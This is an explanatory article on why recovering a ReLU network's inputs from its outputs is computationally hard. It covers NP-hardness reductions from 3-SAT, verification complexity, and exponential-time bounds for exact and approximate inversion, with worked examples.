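# Why it is hard to recover a neural network's inputs from its outputs, and what the halting problem and Rice's theorem have to do with it

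## What does it mean to recover an input from a network's output?

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes a list of numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or codes that stand for the words of a sentence), multiplies and adds them in a fixed order, and produces another list of numbers. Computers do this routinely. *Inversion* means starting with an output and finding an input that produces it, which can be anywhere from trivial to hopeless depending on the network. Engineers use inversion, for example, to sharpen blurred photographs or to find situations in which an automatic controller would misbehave. It can also threaten privacy, since a network's output may reveal the document that somebody fed into it.

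### Layers, units and a very small example

The plainest kind of network is the feedforward network, a stack of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a table of weights W, a list of constants b and an activation function. Given an input x, the layer first computes Wx + b: each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds its own constant. The activation function then changes the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. A layer of this kind computes ReLU(Wx + b), and two of them in a row compute

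ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂).

A network built from such layers is a ReLU network, though its last layer often leaves out the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. Bollig gives an example with three hidden units that computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms sum to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ if x₁ is larger and 0 otherwise.

An even smaller network, with one unit, is enough to show what goes wrong in reverse:

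y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The *preimage* of an output is the set of all inputs that the network maps to it. Suppose the output is 0.5. Because the output is positive, ReLU changed nothing, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0.5. The preimage is therefore the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, which includes (0.75, 0.75), (1.5, 0) and (−98.5, 100). If the output is 0, then x₁ + x₂ − 1 was zero or less, so the preimage is the half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. No input gives −2, so its preimage is the empty set.

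Addition and ReLU both lose information. Many pairs of numbers have the same sum, whatever that sum is. A positive ReLU output y can come only from the input y, but an output of 0 can come from any input less than or equal to 0 (*An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, 2022). For whole networks, *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) points out that even a single output value generally has a preimage made of unbounded regions.

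### Three tasks, two obstacles

"Recovering the input" can mean three tasks: *deciding* whether any permitted input gives the output, *finding* such an input, or *identifying* the particular input that someone used, which is the most demanding. In *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, Duman Keles and Hegde (2023) formulate inversion in the first two ways, as a yes/no question about whether a target output lies within the network's range and as a search for an input that produces it.

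For the one-unit network, a line of algebra is enough to decide whether an input produces y and to find one if it exists. Such an input exists exactly when y ≥ 0, and (y + 1, 0) is then an example. But it is impossible to identify which input was actually used from the output alone. If somebody fed in (0.75, 0.75) and passed on only the output, 0.5, even a faster computer could not tell whether the input was (0.75, 0.75) or (1.5, 0), because both produce 0.5.

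Outside knowledge might make it possible to recover the input. An observer who knows that x₁ was 0.2 can conclude that x₂ was 1.3. If the only permitted inputs are zeros and ones, an output of 1 can only have come from (1, 1), but an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three pairs. A claim that an input is or isn't recoverable therefore means little unless we know which inputs were possible.

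After missing information, the second obstacle is the amount of computation required. On any given input, each ReLU unit's output is either positive or zero, and the list of which units are which is the *activation pattern*. As *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) notes, once the pattern is known, recovering the input only requires solving a simple linear system. But there can be a huge number of patterns to search. Forets and Schilling compute preimages by working backwards through the layers and splitting the space into regions at every ReLU layer. In a worked example with two units, they start from the band 0 ≤ −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ ≤ 1 and pull it back through the ReLUs. Three of the four possible patterns contribute a region, and the fourth contributes nothing. With k layers of n units each, the number of regions can grow like 2 to the power kn, and a hundred units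 allow about 10³⁰ patterns. In experiments on wider networks, Forets and Schilling noticed that most of the regions were empty, but the search still has to locate the others.

The two obstacles are independent of each other. Forets and Schilling also trained a network with six hidden units to imitate the parabola x²/20 and asked which inputs give an output between 100 and 105. Their algorithm returned the complete answer, two intervals, one from −80.88 to −77.35 and the other from 68.46 to 71.48. Cost was no problem at all, and yet an observer with that output could not say whether the input was positive or negative. (On the true parabola the inputs lie near 45 and −45. The network had seen only inputs between −20 and 20, and inversion recovers what a network computes, however far that is from what its makers had in mind.)

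### What the observer holds

How much information is lost depends on which of the network's outputs the observer can see. The observer learns least from a label alone, which is the name of the category with the highest score. A label chosen from a thousand categories carries at most about 10 bits, while a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness takes 6,272 bits, so no method can match labels to images one to one.

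A list of probabilities gives the observer much more information, with a thousand numbers in place of one name. Classifiers commonly compute these probabilities with a final function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Some information about the scores is still lost, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

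Other observers have an *embedding*, a single vector, often of several hundred numbers or more, that a network computes to represent a whole text or image for purposes such as search. Observers with the most access have all the *hidden states*, the vectors that the network computes between its input and its output. Having more numbers may remove the first obstacle but not the second. *MixCon* (2020) considers an observer who has a hidden vector and every weight of the network that computed it. An efficient method can recover the input from the vector after one ReLU layer, but after two layers even approximate recovery is hard in general.

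The observer may or may not know the network's weights. Someone who knows them can analyze the network's equations and test any guess by running their own copy. Someone who doesn't must query the running system, if its owner allows that, or rely on whatever outputs they happen to see. Hardness results in complexity theory usually assume the observer knows every weight, so the difficulty they establish doesn't come from keeping the weights secret.

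All of this concerns recovering an input given to a trained network, whose weights no longer change. Recovering the examples used to train the network is a different problem, called *training-data reconstruction*. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and keeps adjusting W and b to improve the outputs. Afterwards only the adjusted weights remain. If a patient pastes a medical record into a chatbot, the reply depends directly on that record. A record in the chatbot's training data slightly changed many weights, as did the rest of the data, and recovering it means inverting the training procedure, which is a function from whole data sets to weights. An answer about one problem does not carry over to the other.

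### How computer scientists measure difficulty

A *decision problem* is a family of questions with yes/no answers; each single question is an instance. The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, where each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or", and the formula demands that every clause be true. Bollig uses this one:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

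The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Here the answer is yes, for instance with X₂ and X₃ both true. The three tasks again differ in difficulty. Deciding whether such an assignment exists and finding one are easy for this formula, but knowing only that the formula came out true isn't enough to identify the assignment that was used, because ten of the sixteen possible assignments make it true.

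An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the size of the instance, such as n² or n³. The class *P* contains every decision problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Trying every assignment does not run in polynomial time. A formula with a hundred variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, and testing a trillion of them per second would take about 40 billion years.

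*NP* is the class of problems whose yes-answers anyone can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. 3-SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is easy to check. *co-NP* is the class of problems whose no-answers anyone can check in the same way. "Is this formula false under every assignment?" is in co-NP because one satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Questions about networks come in the same two forms. *Reachability* is the question of whether any permitted input leads to an output in a given set, and *verification* is the question of whether every permitted input does.

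A *reduction* translates one problem into another. To show that a problem B is hard, one translates a known hard problem into B, not the other way around. For example, if a fast procedure turns every 3-SAT formula into an instance of B with the same answer, then a fast algorithm for B would also solve 3-SAT, so B is at least as hard. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability of logical formulas is NP-complete, and this remains true for 3-SAT, where each clause has three literals. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists, though most researchers expect that none does.

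These results concern the *worst case*. If P and NP differ, as most expect, NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm solves every instance correctly, but most instances may still be easy. For example, a 3-SAT formula in which every clause has at least one un-negated variable is easy, because setting every variable to true satisfies it.

*Undecidable* is stronger than any of these terms. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance in finite time. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Inverting a feedforward ReLU network with exactly specified weights is decidable, because the network has finitely many activation patterns, and a standard method called linear programming can test whether the equations and inequalities for each pattern have a common solution. Testing every pattern always finishes, though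 it may take longer than the age of the universe.

### ReLU units as logic gates

To connect 3-SAT with networks one needs a network that does logic, and the one-unit example is already a piece of one. Restrict its inputs to 0 for false and 1 for true. Then ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and equals 0 in the other three cases, so

AND(a, b) = ReLU(a + b − 1) and NOT a = 1 − a.

In *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, Bates (2026) writes the second gate as ReLU(1 − a), which gives the same result on these values. Combining the gates gives OR(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

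*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) notes that a single ReLU unit can compute neither "or" nor "exclusive or" (true when exactly one input is true). Such a unit computes ReLU(va + wb + c) from inputs a and b. Inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so c is at most 0. Inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must each give 1, so v and w both equal 1 − c. Inputs (1, 1) then give 2 − c, which is at least 2, but the correct output is 1 for "or" and 0 for "exclusive or". A network with a second layer can compute both.

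AND and NOT gates are enough to build any *Boolean circuit*, a fixed, finite arrangement of gates without loops. Bates chains gates into units that add binary numbers, then builds networks that simulate an idealised computer step by step. The weights of these networks are set from the computer's description, without training. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, prove more generally that replacing each gate of a circuit with a small ReLU network gives one large ReLU network that computes the same function, and its size scales with that of the circuit. The simple gates above do logic only on zeros and ones. On (0.75, 0.75), for example, the AND gate returns 0.5, which is neither true nor false. The NP-hardness proof for networks with real-valued inputs must account for such inputs.

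Circuits also provide an example in which the output contains all the information needed to recover the input, but the recovery may take too much computation. Binary multiplication can be done by a Boolean circuit, and Kratsios and colleagues list a ReLU version for B-bit numbers whose depth and width are each B². Suppose the inputs are two large prime numbers, with the smaller one first. Their product has only one factorisation into primes, so the output determines the input. Yet nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the two primes on an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption depends on that. Someone who knows every weight of the network and its exact output may therefore still have no practical way to compute the input.

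## Why is finding an input for a given output NP-hard?

Inverting the multiplication network is only as hard as factoring, which may turn out to be easy. NP-hardness is stronger evidence of difficulty, because a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, including factoring. Qi Lei, Ajil Jalal, Inderjit Dhillon and Alexandros Dimakis proved in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* that inverting ReLU networks is NP-hard. Their reduction turns any 3-SAT formula into a network and a target output, such that some input produces the target if and only if some assignment makes the formula true.

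### From a formula to a network

The network has one input for each variable, which is +1 for true and −1 for false. Each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) and becomes one ReLU unit. The unit multiplies each variable by −1 if it appears in the clause without a "not", by +1 if it appears with one, and by 0 if it doesn't appear. It then sums these products, subtracts 2, and applies ReLU. A final unit adds up the outputs of the clause units, and the target output is 0.

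With these weights, a true literal contributes −1 to the sum (either −1 times +1, or +1 times −1), and a false literal contributes +1. If all three literals are false, the clause is false and its unit outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. If at least one literal is true, the clause is true and the sum is at most 1, so the input to the ReLU is negative and the unit outputs 0. The network's output is therefore the number of false clauses, and an output of 0 means that the formula is true.

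Take the formula (a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c). Its network is

u₁ = ReLU(−a − b + c − 2)

u₂ = ReLU(a − b − c − 2)

y = u₁ + u₂.

On the input (−1, −1, +1), which makes a and b false and c true, the first unit computes ReLU(1 + 1 + 1 − 2) = 1 and the second computes ReLU(−1 + 1 − 1 − 2) = 0. The output is 1 because the first clause is false. On (+1, +1, +1), both units compute ReLU(−3) = 0, so the output is 0 and the formula is true. Of the eight possible inputs, six give 0 and two give 1.

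Eight possible inputs are few enough to try one by one, but a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with far too many. That network has 100 inputs, 400 hidden units and one output, which is tiny by modern standards. Writing it down is easy because it only requires filling in a table of 40,000 weights, all but 1,200 of them zero. Duman Keles and Hegde put the time for this construction at the number of clauses times the number of variables. Because the construction is quick, a fast inversion algorithm would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

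This shows that it is hard to *decide* whether a suitable input exists. Someone trying to recover an input often knows that one exists, because somebody ran the network to get the output. In the worst case, knowing this doesn't make finding one any easier, because a fast method for finding inputs could also be used to decide quickly whether they exist. Suppose a method could always find a suitable input within n³ steps, for a network of size n, provided that one exists. To decide whether a formula is satisfiable, one could build its network, run the method for n³ steps and run the network on whatever the method returns. If the output is 0, the formula is satisfiable. If the output is anything else, or the method returned nothing, it isn't.

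### A loophole for real-valued inputs

So far, each input has had to be +1 or −1. Most networks accept any real number, and the proof fails without that restriction. On the input (0, 0, 0), every clause unit computes ReLU(0 − 2) = 0, so the output is 0 for any formula, even an unsatisfiable one.

A formula that is never true shows the failure. One such formula has eight clauses on a, b and c, one for each way of choosing which of the three variables to negate. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the answer to the 3-SAT question is no, and the network outputs 1 on each of the eight inputs made of +1s and −1s. Yet it outputs 0 on (0, 0, 0) and on any other input whose three values all lie between −2/3 and 2/3. An inversion algorithm that returned one of these points would be correct, but its answer would not show whether the formula can be satisfied.

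Lei and colleagues repair the proof with two additions. The first is a clamp, which replaces any input above 1 by 1 and any input below −1 by −1 and leaves everything in between alone. Two ReLU layers are enough for this, because the clamped value of an input z is

v = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(z + 1)).

For z = 7, the inner ReLU gives 8 and the outer one gives ReLU(−6) = 0, so v is 1. For z = 0.3, they give 1.3 and 0.7, so v is 0.3, unchanged from z. The clause units then take the clamped values as input.

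The second addition is another output, equal to the sum of the absolute values |v₁| + … + |vₙ|. ReLU units can compute it because |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). The target is now the pair (0, n), where n is the number of variables. No clamped value is larger than 1 in size, so n of them can add up to n only if every one is exactly +1 or −1. That brings back the original setting, in which the first output counts false clauses. For the two-clause formula above, the target is (0, 3):

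| Input | First output | Second output | On target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 3 | yes |
| (5, 1, 2) | 0 | 3 | yes |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 1 | 3 | no |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | 0 | 2.5 | no |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no |

Without the clamp, one large input could make up for others that are zero. With four variables, for example, (0, 0, 0, 4) would have the right total.

Inversion is NP-hard for ReLU networks with four layers, real-valued inputs and only two outputs. One detail of the published construction needs a small correction. It uses one unit in the third layer to compute the sum of all the positive parts and another to compute the sum of all the negative parts. A ReLU unit can't compute either sum, because it adds its inputs before replacing a negative result with zero. Using two units for each input solves the problem, and the network remains small.

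### Why a correct answer is easy to check

NP-hardness only sets a lower limit on difficulty, and some NP-hard problems are much harder than anything in NP. But inverting ReLU networks is in NP as well as NP-hard, so it is NP-complete, and every yes-answer must have short evidence.

If the inputs are +1s and −1s, the input itself is the evidence, and a checker can verify it by running the network forwards. A real-valued input can have too many digits, or endlessly many, for a checker to read in polynomial time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017), a paper on checking the safety of neural networks, proposed the input as evidence but didn't show that a short one always exists. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) pointed out this gap and fixed it by using the activation pattern as evidence instead.

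The pattern takes one bit per ReLU unit. Once a unit is declared on or off, the awkward equation "output = ReLU(s)", where s is the unit's weighted sum, turns into simple conditions, which Sälzer and Lange write as follows:

- if the unit is on, s ≥ 0 and the output equals s;
- if the unit is off, s ≤ 0 and the output equals 0.

All the conditions, including those on the input and the output, are now linear, so linear programming can check the pattern in polynomial time. For example, we can ask whether any real input makes the two-clause network output 1 without the clamp. If the evidence is "first unit on, second unit off", the conditions are −a − b + c − 2 = 1 and a − b − c − 2 ≤ 0. The inputs (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 3) each satisfy both conditions.

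This kind of evidence also fixes the original argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one with reasonably few digits, so a short input exists whenever any input does. But checking is easy only because someone else has supplied the right pattern.

Several easy cases confirm that the difficulty lies in finding the pattern. A network without ReLUs has no pattern to find, and Bollig notes that reachability for such a network reduces to a single linear program. A network with ten ReLU units has at most 1,024 patterns, which is few enough to test them all, even if the network has a million inputs. More generally, Sälzer and Lange show that reachability takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

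A single ReLU layer is easy for yet another reason: if the observer sees the output of every unit, the output already reveals the pattern. Lei and colleagues use this to invert one layer with one linear program. With two layers the observer no longer sees which units in the first layer were on. Lei and colleagues give the example

y = ReLU(ReLU(z₁ + 2z₂) − ReLU(3z₁ + z₂)).

The inputs (−1, 1) and (1, 3) both give 1, but their midpoint, (0, 2), gives 2. This can't happen with a single layer, where any point between two solutions is also a solution. Here the two solutions come from different on/off patterns, since the second hidden unit is off at (−1, 1) and both units are on at (1, 3). The preimage consists of pieces that a single linear program can't describe.

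### Reachability, and a proof that needed mending

Inversion is a special case of reachability in which the target set contains a single output. Katz et al. studied reachability two years before Lei et al.'s paper, to prove that networks for aircraft collision avoidance never give certain kinds of advice. They also used a reduction from 3-SAT, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a three-input OR gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), where each q is the value of a literal in the clause. The formula is true if the clause values sum to the number of clauses.

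This construction has a loophole too, now at 0.5 instead of 0. Katz and colleagues tried to close it by adding, for each input x between 0 and 1, a small network that computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small number ε, and by requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only values of x within ε of 0 or 1 could pass the test. Sälzer and Lange showed that the claim is false. At x = 2ε both terms are 0, which is within the permitted range, and in fact every x from 0 to 1 passes. The consequences are easy to work out. Set every input to 0.5. Each literal is then 0.5 whether it is negated or not, the three literals in a clause add up to 1.5, and the clause value is 1. Every formula would appear to be satisfiable.

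As Sälzer and Lange say, there was never any reason to doubt the theorem itself, and a later version of the *Reluplex* paper repairs the test. Their own repair replaces it by

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

and requires the result to be 0. The expression equals |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. It is much the same idea as the absolute values in the inversion proof: measure how far each input is from the halfway point and accept only the greatest permitted distance.

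### How small can a hard network be?

One might hope that hardness requires a deep network with many outputs. Sälzer and Lange show that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough, if the permitted inputs lie between 0 and 1. They combine the two parts of the proof into one sum. For the formula (a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c), it simplifies to

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − ReLU(c − a − b) − ReLU(a − b − c),

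where each absolute value takes two ReLU units. The target is 1.5. The three absolute values add up to 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1, and each false clause subtracts 1. The input (1, 1, 1) gives 1.5, (0, 0, 1) gives 0.5 because the first clause is false, and the loophole (½, ½, ½) gives 0. In general, a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m hidden units and a target of n/2. None of this contradicts the easy inversion of a single layer. There the observer sees every unit's output separately, but here the final sum mixes them together and conceals which units were on.

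The constructions so far use a few specific weights, such as −1, 0, ½ and 1, but the hardness does not depend on these particular values. Sälzer and Lange prove that, for any choice of one negative and one positive fraction, reachability remains NP-hard when every weight and constant in the network is one of those two numbers or zero. Their proof uses networks with eight layers.

Other papers remove further conditions. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) allows all real inputs and keeps the single hidden layer and the single output. Deciding whether any input gives a positive output is still NP-complete. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers networks with only two inputs and asks whether a network can produce every real number as an output. This is also NP-hard, although it takes only polynomial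 time for networks with one input. Two inputs can encode a large problem because a number can have many digits, and the paper includes a construction whose early layers extract choices from the digits one after another.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that even ReLU networks with layers only three units wide can encode 3-SAT. It represents each assignment by a specially chosen input, and among these inputs, the network outputs 0 on exactly those whose assignments make the formula true. Counting the chosen inputs that give 0 is therefore the same as counting satisfying assignments, which is #P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. So if we want to identify which of the chosen inputs produced a 0, there is no fast way in the worst case even to count the candidates, unless #P-complete problems can be solved quickly.

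### From finding a bad input to proving there is none

Verification is reachability with the yes and no answers swapped. For example, the answer to "Is every output safe?" is no exactly when the answer to "Can some permitted input reach an unsafe output?" is yes. With inputs of +1 and −1, the output of the first network in this section is always at least 1 if every assignment makes at least one clause false, which means the formula is never true. Verification is therefore co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in co-NP. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists reachability as NP-complete and several questions about all inputs as co-NP-complete.

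This makes it harder to show that a network is safe than to show that it is unsafe. One bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, and anyone can check it by running the network. Nobody knows of a kind of safety proof that is comparably short for every safe network, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists.

### Formulas, not training data

The reduction sets the network's weights from a logical formula rather than by training. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that a network trained to recognise faces or translate sentences is hard to invert. Even a network built from a formula can be easy to invert, since setting every input to +1 in the two-clause example produces the required output.

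Nor can any single network be NP-hard to invert. A given network has a fixed number of activation patterns, however large, and hardness in this sense concerns how quickly the work grows as the networks do. (For networks built from formulas it may grow very fast: under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, Duman Keles and Hegde show that the worst case takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n inputs.)

Sälzer and Lange, however, argue that practical networks easily meet the requirements for hardness, since almost any network has a hidden layer and some positive, negative and zero weights. This is a good reason not to expect a fast algorithm that works for all networks of an ordinary shape, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular trained network is hard to invert, because the easy networks have the same features.

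The experiments in *Reluplex* give some idea of how much the difficulty can vary. Katz and colleagues tested trained networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and so up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, activation patterns. Their program lets the ReLU equations be wrong at first, corrects them as it goes, and splits the problem into on and off cases only when it has to. It proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The proofs took about 11 minutes per network on average and about 52,000 case splits in total. The program ran out of time trying to prove that another network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically.

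A comparison on eight simpler questions points to the same source of difficulty as the theory. Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and related optimisation problems, answered three within about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, those five were the ones where it had to divide the problem into cases. *Reluplex* answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Some networks can be inverted with almost no search for a pattern. Lei and colleagues, whose paper also contains the hardness theorem, prove that if the weights are random and each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before, inversion takes polynomial time with high probability.

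## Does it help to accept an approximate answer or to ask only whether the answer is unique?

NP-hardness puts only a weak limit on how fast inversion can be. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm inverts every ReLU network, but an algorithm that takes 2 to the power √n steps could still exist, and for n = 100 inputs that is only 1,024 steps. Computer scientists rule out such algorithms by making stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. The same assumptions help determine whether two tasks that sound easier than exact inversion really are: finding an input whose output is close to the target, and finding out whether the input is unique.

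### How many steps exact inversion takes

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from work by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Francis Zane around 2000, is the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time, meaning that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2ᶜⁿ steps. The constant must be well below 1 because a randomised method that Uwe Schöning published in 1999 takes about (4/3)ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that is about 3 trillion steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every assignment.

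Longer clauses seem to leave less room for such savings. In k-SAT, every clause has k literals. The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2 to the power (1 − ε)n steps. If it is true, no algorithm is much faster than trying every assignment when the clauses are long enough.

Duman Keles and Hegde carry this bound over to inversion with a small change to the 3-SAT construction. Each clause unit now subtracts k − 1 instead of 2, so it outputs 1 if all k literals are false and 0 otherwise. The network still has one input per variable, so an algorithm that inverted every such network in 2 to the power 0.9n steps would solve k-SAT at that speed for every k, which would make the strong hypothesis false. Adding the clamp and the second output from the original proof extends the bound to four-layer networks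 with real-valued inputs. If every input is +1 or −1, trying every combination takes 2ⁿ runs of the network, and no method can be much faster if the bound holds.

For n = 50 inputs, 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵, so a computer that tested a trillion combinations of input values per second would need 19 minutes. For 100 inputs, it would need 40 billion years. A method that reduced the exponent by a tenth would cut these times to 35 seconds and 39 million years.

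These figures illustrate how fast the work grows, but neither hypothesis implies them for a particular n. The weaker hypothesis is even less informative, because nobody knows c. If c were 0.01, the bound would be two steps for 100 inputs and would reach 2¹⁰⁰ only at 10,000 inputs.

### Accepting an output that is close

Many users of inversion don't need an exact match. For example, someone can restore a damaged photograph by looking for the nearest picture that an image-generating network can produce, without expecting it to match the photograph pixel for pixel. *Approximate inversion* is the problem of deciding whether some input produces an output within a given distance δ of the target.

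The ℓₚ norm is one of several ways to measure that distance. It raises the size of the error in each output to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 the distance is the sum of the error sizes, and with p = 2 it is straight-line distance.

A tolerance does not help with the networks built from formulas, because their outputs are whole numbers when the inputs are +1 or −1. An output within ½ of 0 must be exactly 0, so it still means that no clause is false. Real-valued inputs need one more device, since an input could now be slightly off. Duman Keles and Hegde first clamp each input to a value v between 0 and 1 and then compute

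r = ReLU(1 − 4 · ReLU(½ − v)).

Rounding turns every v up to ¼ into 0 and every v from ½ upwards into 1. For example, if v is 0.1, the inner ReLU gives 0.4 and r is 0. If v is 0.9, the inner ReLU gives 0 and r is 1. An extra output, the sum of the distances |v − ½|, has the target n/2. A total error below ¼ then forces every v to lie within ¼ of 0 or 1, so rounding makes the inputs exactly 0 or 1 again.

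Duman Keles and Hegde do not apply this device to 3-SAT. For odd p they start from the *closest vector problem*, which supplies n vectors and a target point and asks whether some sum of whole-number multiples of the vectors lies within a given distance of the target. In the variant they use, each multiple is 0 or 1, so one has to choose a subset of the vectors. The network has a single layer. It computes the difference between the chosen sum and the target, and passes each coordinate s of this difference through two units, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s). One of them outputs |s| and the other 0, so the distance between the network's output and zero equals the distance between the sum and the target. Under the strong hypothesis, this again takes about 2ⁿ steps for n inputs. (The published construction gives each vector two inputs, which would halve the exponent. The second one is unnecessary when inputs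 are 0 or 1, and leaving it out restores the bound.)

Nobody has proved the same bound for the closest vector problem when p is even, which includes ordinary distance (p = 2). For this case, Duman Keles and Hegde use two problems about graphs, which are points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). *Half-clique* is the problem of deciding whether half of a graph's vertices can be chosen so that every two are joined. Their version also gives the edges weights and limits the total weight. *Vertex cover* is the problem of deciding whether some set of q vertices touches every edge, and its reduction is short enough to follow in full.

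Give each vertex an input, 0 if it belongs to the cover and 1 if it doesn't. For an edge between vertices i and j, compute 2(zᵢ + zⱼ) − 1. This is −1 or 1 if the cover touches the edge and 3 if it doesn't. One more term is zero only if the cover has exactly q vertices. As before, each term s becomes the pair ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), and the target is zero everywhere. Take the graph a–b–c, with two edges, and q = 1. The size term can be 2(a + b + c − 2), and with p = 2 the squared distance from the target must not exceed 2, the number of edges:

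| Proposed cover | Input (a, b, c) | Edge terms | Size term | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | (1, 0, 1) | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a | (0, 1, 1) | 1, 3 | 0 | 10 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0, 0) | −1, −1 | −4 | 18 |

The only cover of the right size is b alone, and only the corresponding input is close enough to the target. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, approximate inversion for even p takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some c > 0. With five layers, the bounds for both odd and even p extend to real-valued inputs.

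The bound for even p is weaker because of the problems that Duman Keles and Hegde started from, not because ordinary distance makes inversion easier. Combining their rounding device with the clause-counting network for k-SAT makes the argument work for every p and gives the 2ⁿ bound, though the network needs a few more layers. Their own reductions show that a single layer is enough if the inputs must be 0 or 1.

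### How much error is too much?

In these reductions, the distances that separate success from failure can be very close. In a graph with 1,000 edges, an input that encodes a cover of the right size lies at a distance of √1000, about 31.62, from the target. An input that leaves one edge uncovered can lie at √1008, about 31.75. Someone who accepts distances up to half a per cent above the limit would accept both inputs, so the proof gives no reason to think that this person's problem is hard.

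*MixCon* contains a stronger result, in which the gap between success and failure doesn't shrink as the networks grow. It relies on a theorem by Johan Håstad about 3-SAT. A random assignment makes a clause with three different variables false with probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of the clauses. Luca Trevisan later proved a version for formulas in which each variable occurs in at most B clauses.

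Xiaoxiao Li and colleagues turn such a formula into a two-layer network with inputs between −1 and 1. The network outputs each clause unit separately, with target 0, instead of adding the units up. It also outputs |xᵢ| for every input, with target 1, and repeats each of these outputs 100B² times. The copies penalize fractional inputs. If an input falls short of +1 or −1 by Δ, the copies add 100B²Δ² to the squared error, while the input can improve at most B clause outputs, each by an amount proportional to Δ. An input vector whose output is close enough to the target can therefore be rounded to +1s and −1s, and the resulting assignment satisfies more than 7/8 of the clauses by a clear margin.

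It follows that if RP ≠ NP, a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, then for some fixed ε > 0 no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an input whose root-mean-square error across the outputs is below ε, even when an exact solution exists. *RP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some polynomial-time randomised algorithm never returns yes when the correct answer is no, and returns yes at least half the time when the correct answer is yes. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the required time is close to exponential in n.

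However, the constant is extremely small. The proof takes B to be at least 10 million and rules out errors up to 1/(60B), which is less than two billionths per output. It also uses at least 10¹⁶ copies of each |xᵢ|. So the theorem proves that the difficulty remains at some fixed level of precision, but it doesn't cover an error of one per cent, or even one in a million.

An input can also be approximately right in two ways. Its output may be close to the target, or the input itself may be close to one that gives the target exactly. In the *MixCon* construction, nearby inputs always have nearby outputs, so if the first kind of approximation is hard to find, so is the second. Nearby outputs don't guarantee nearby inputs, though, because inputs that are far apart can have the same output. Someone who wants to know what was actually in a photograph or a medical record needs the second kind.

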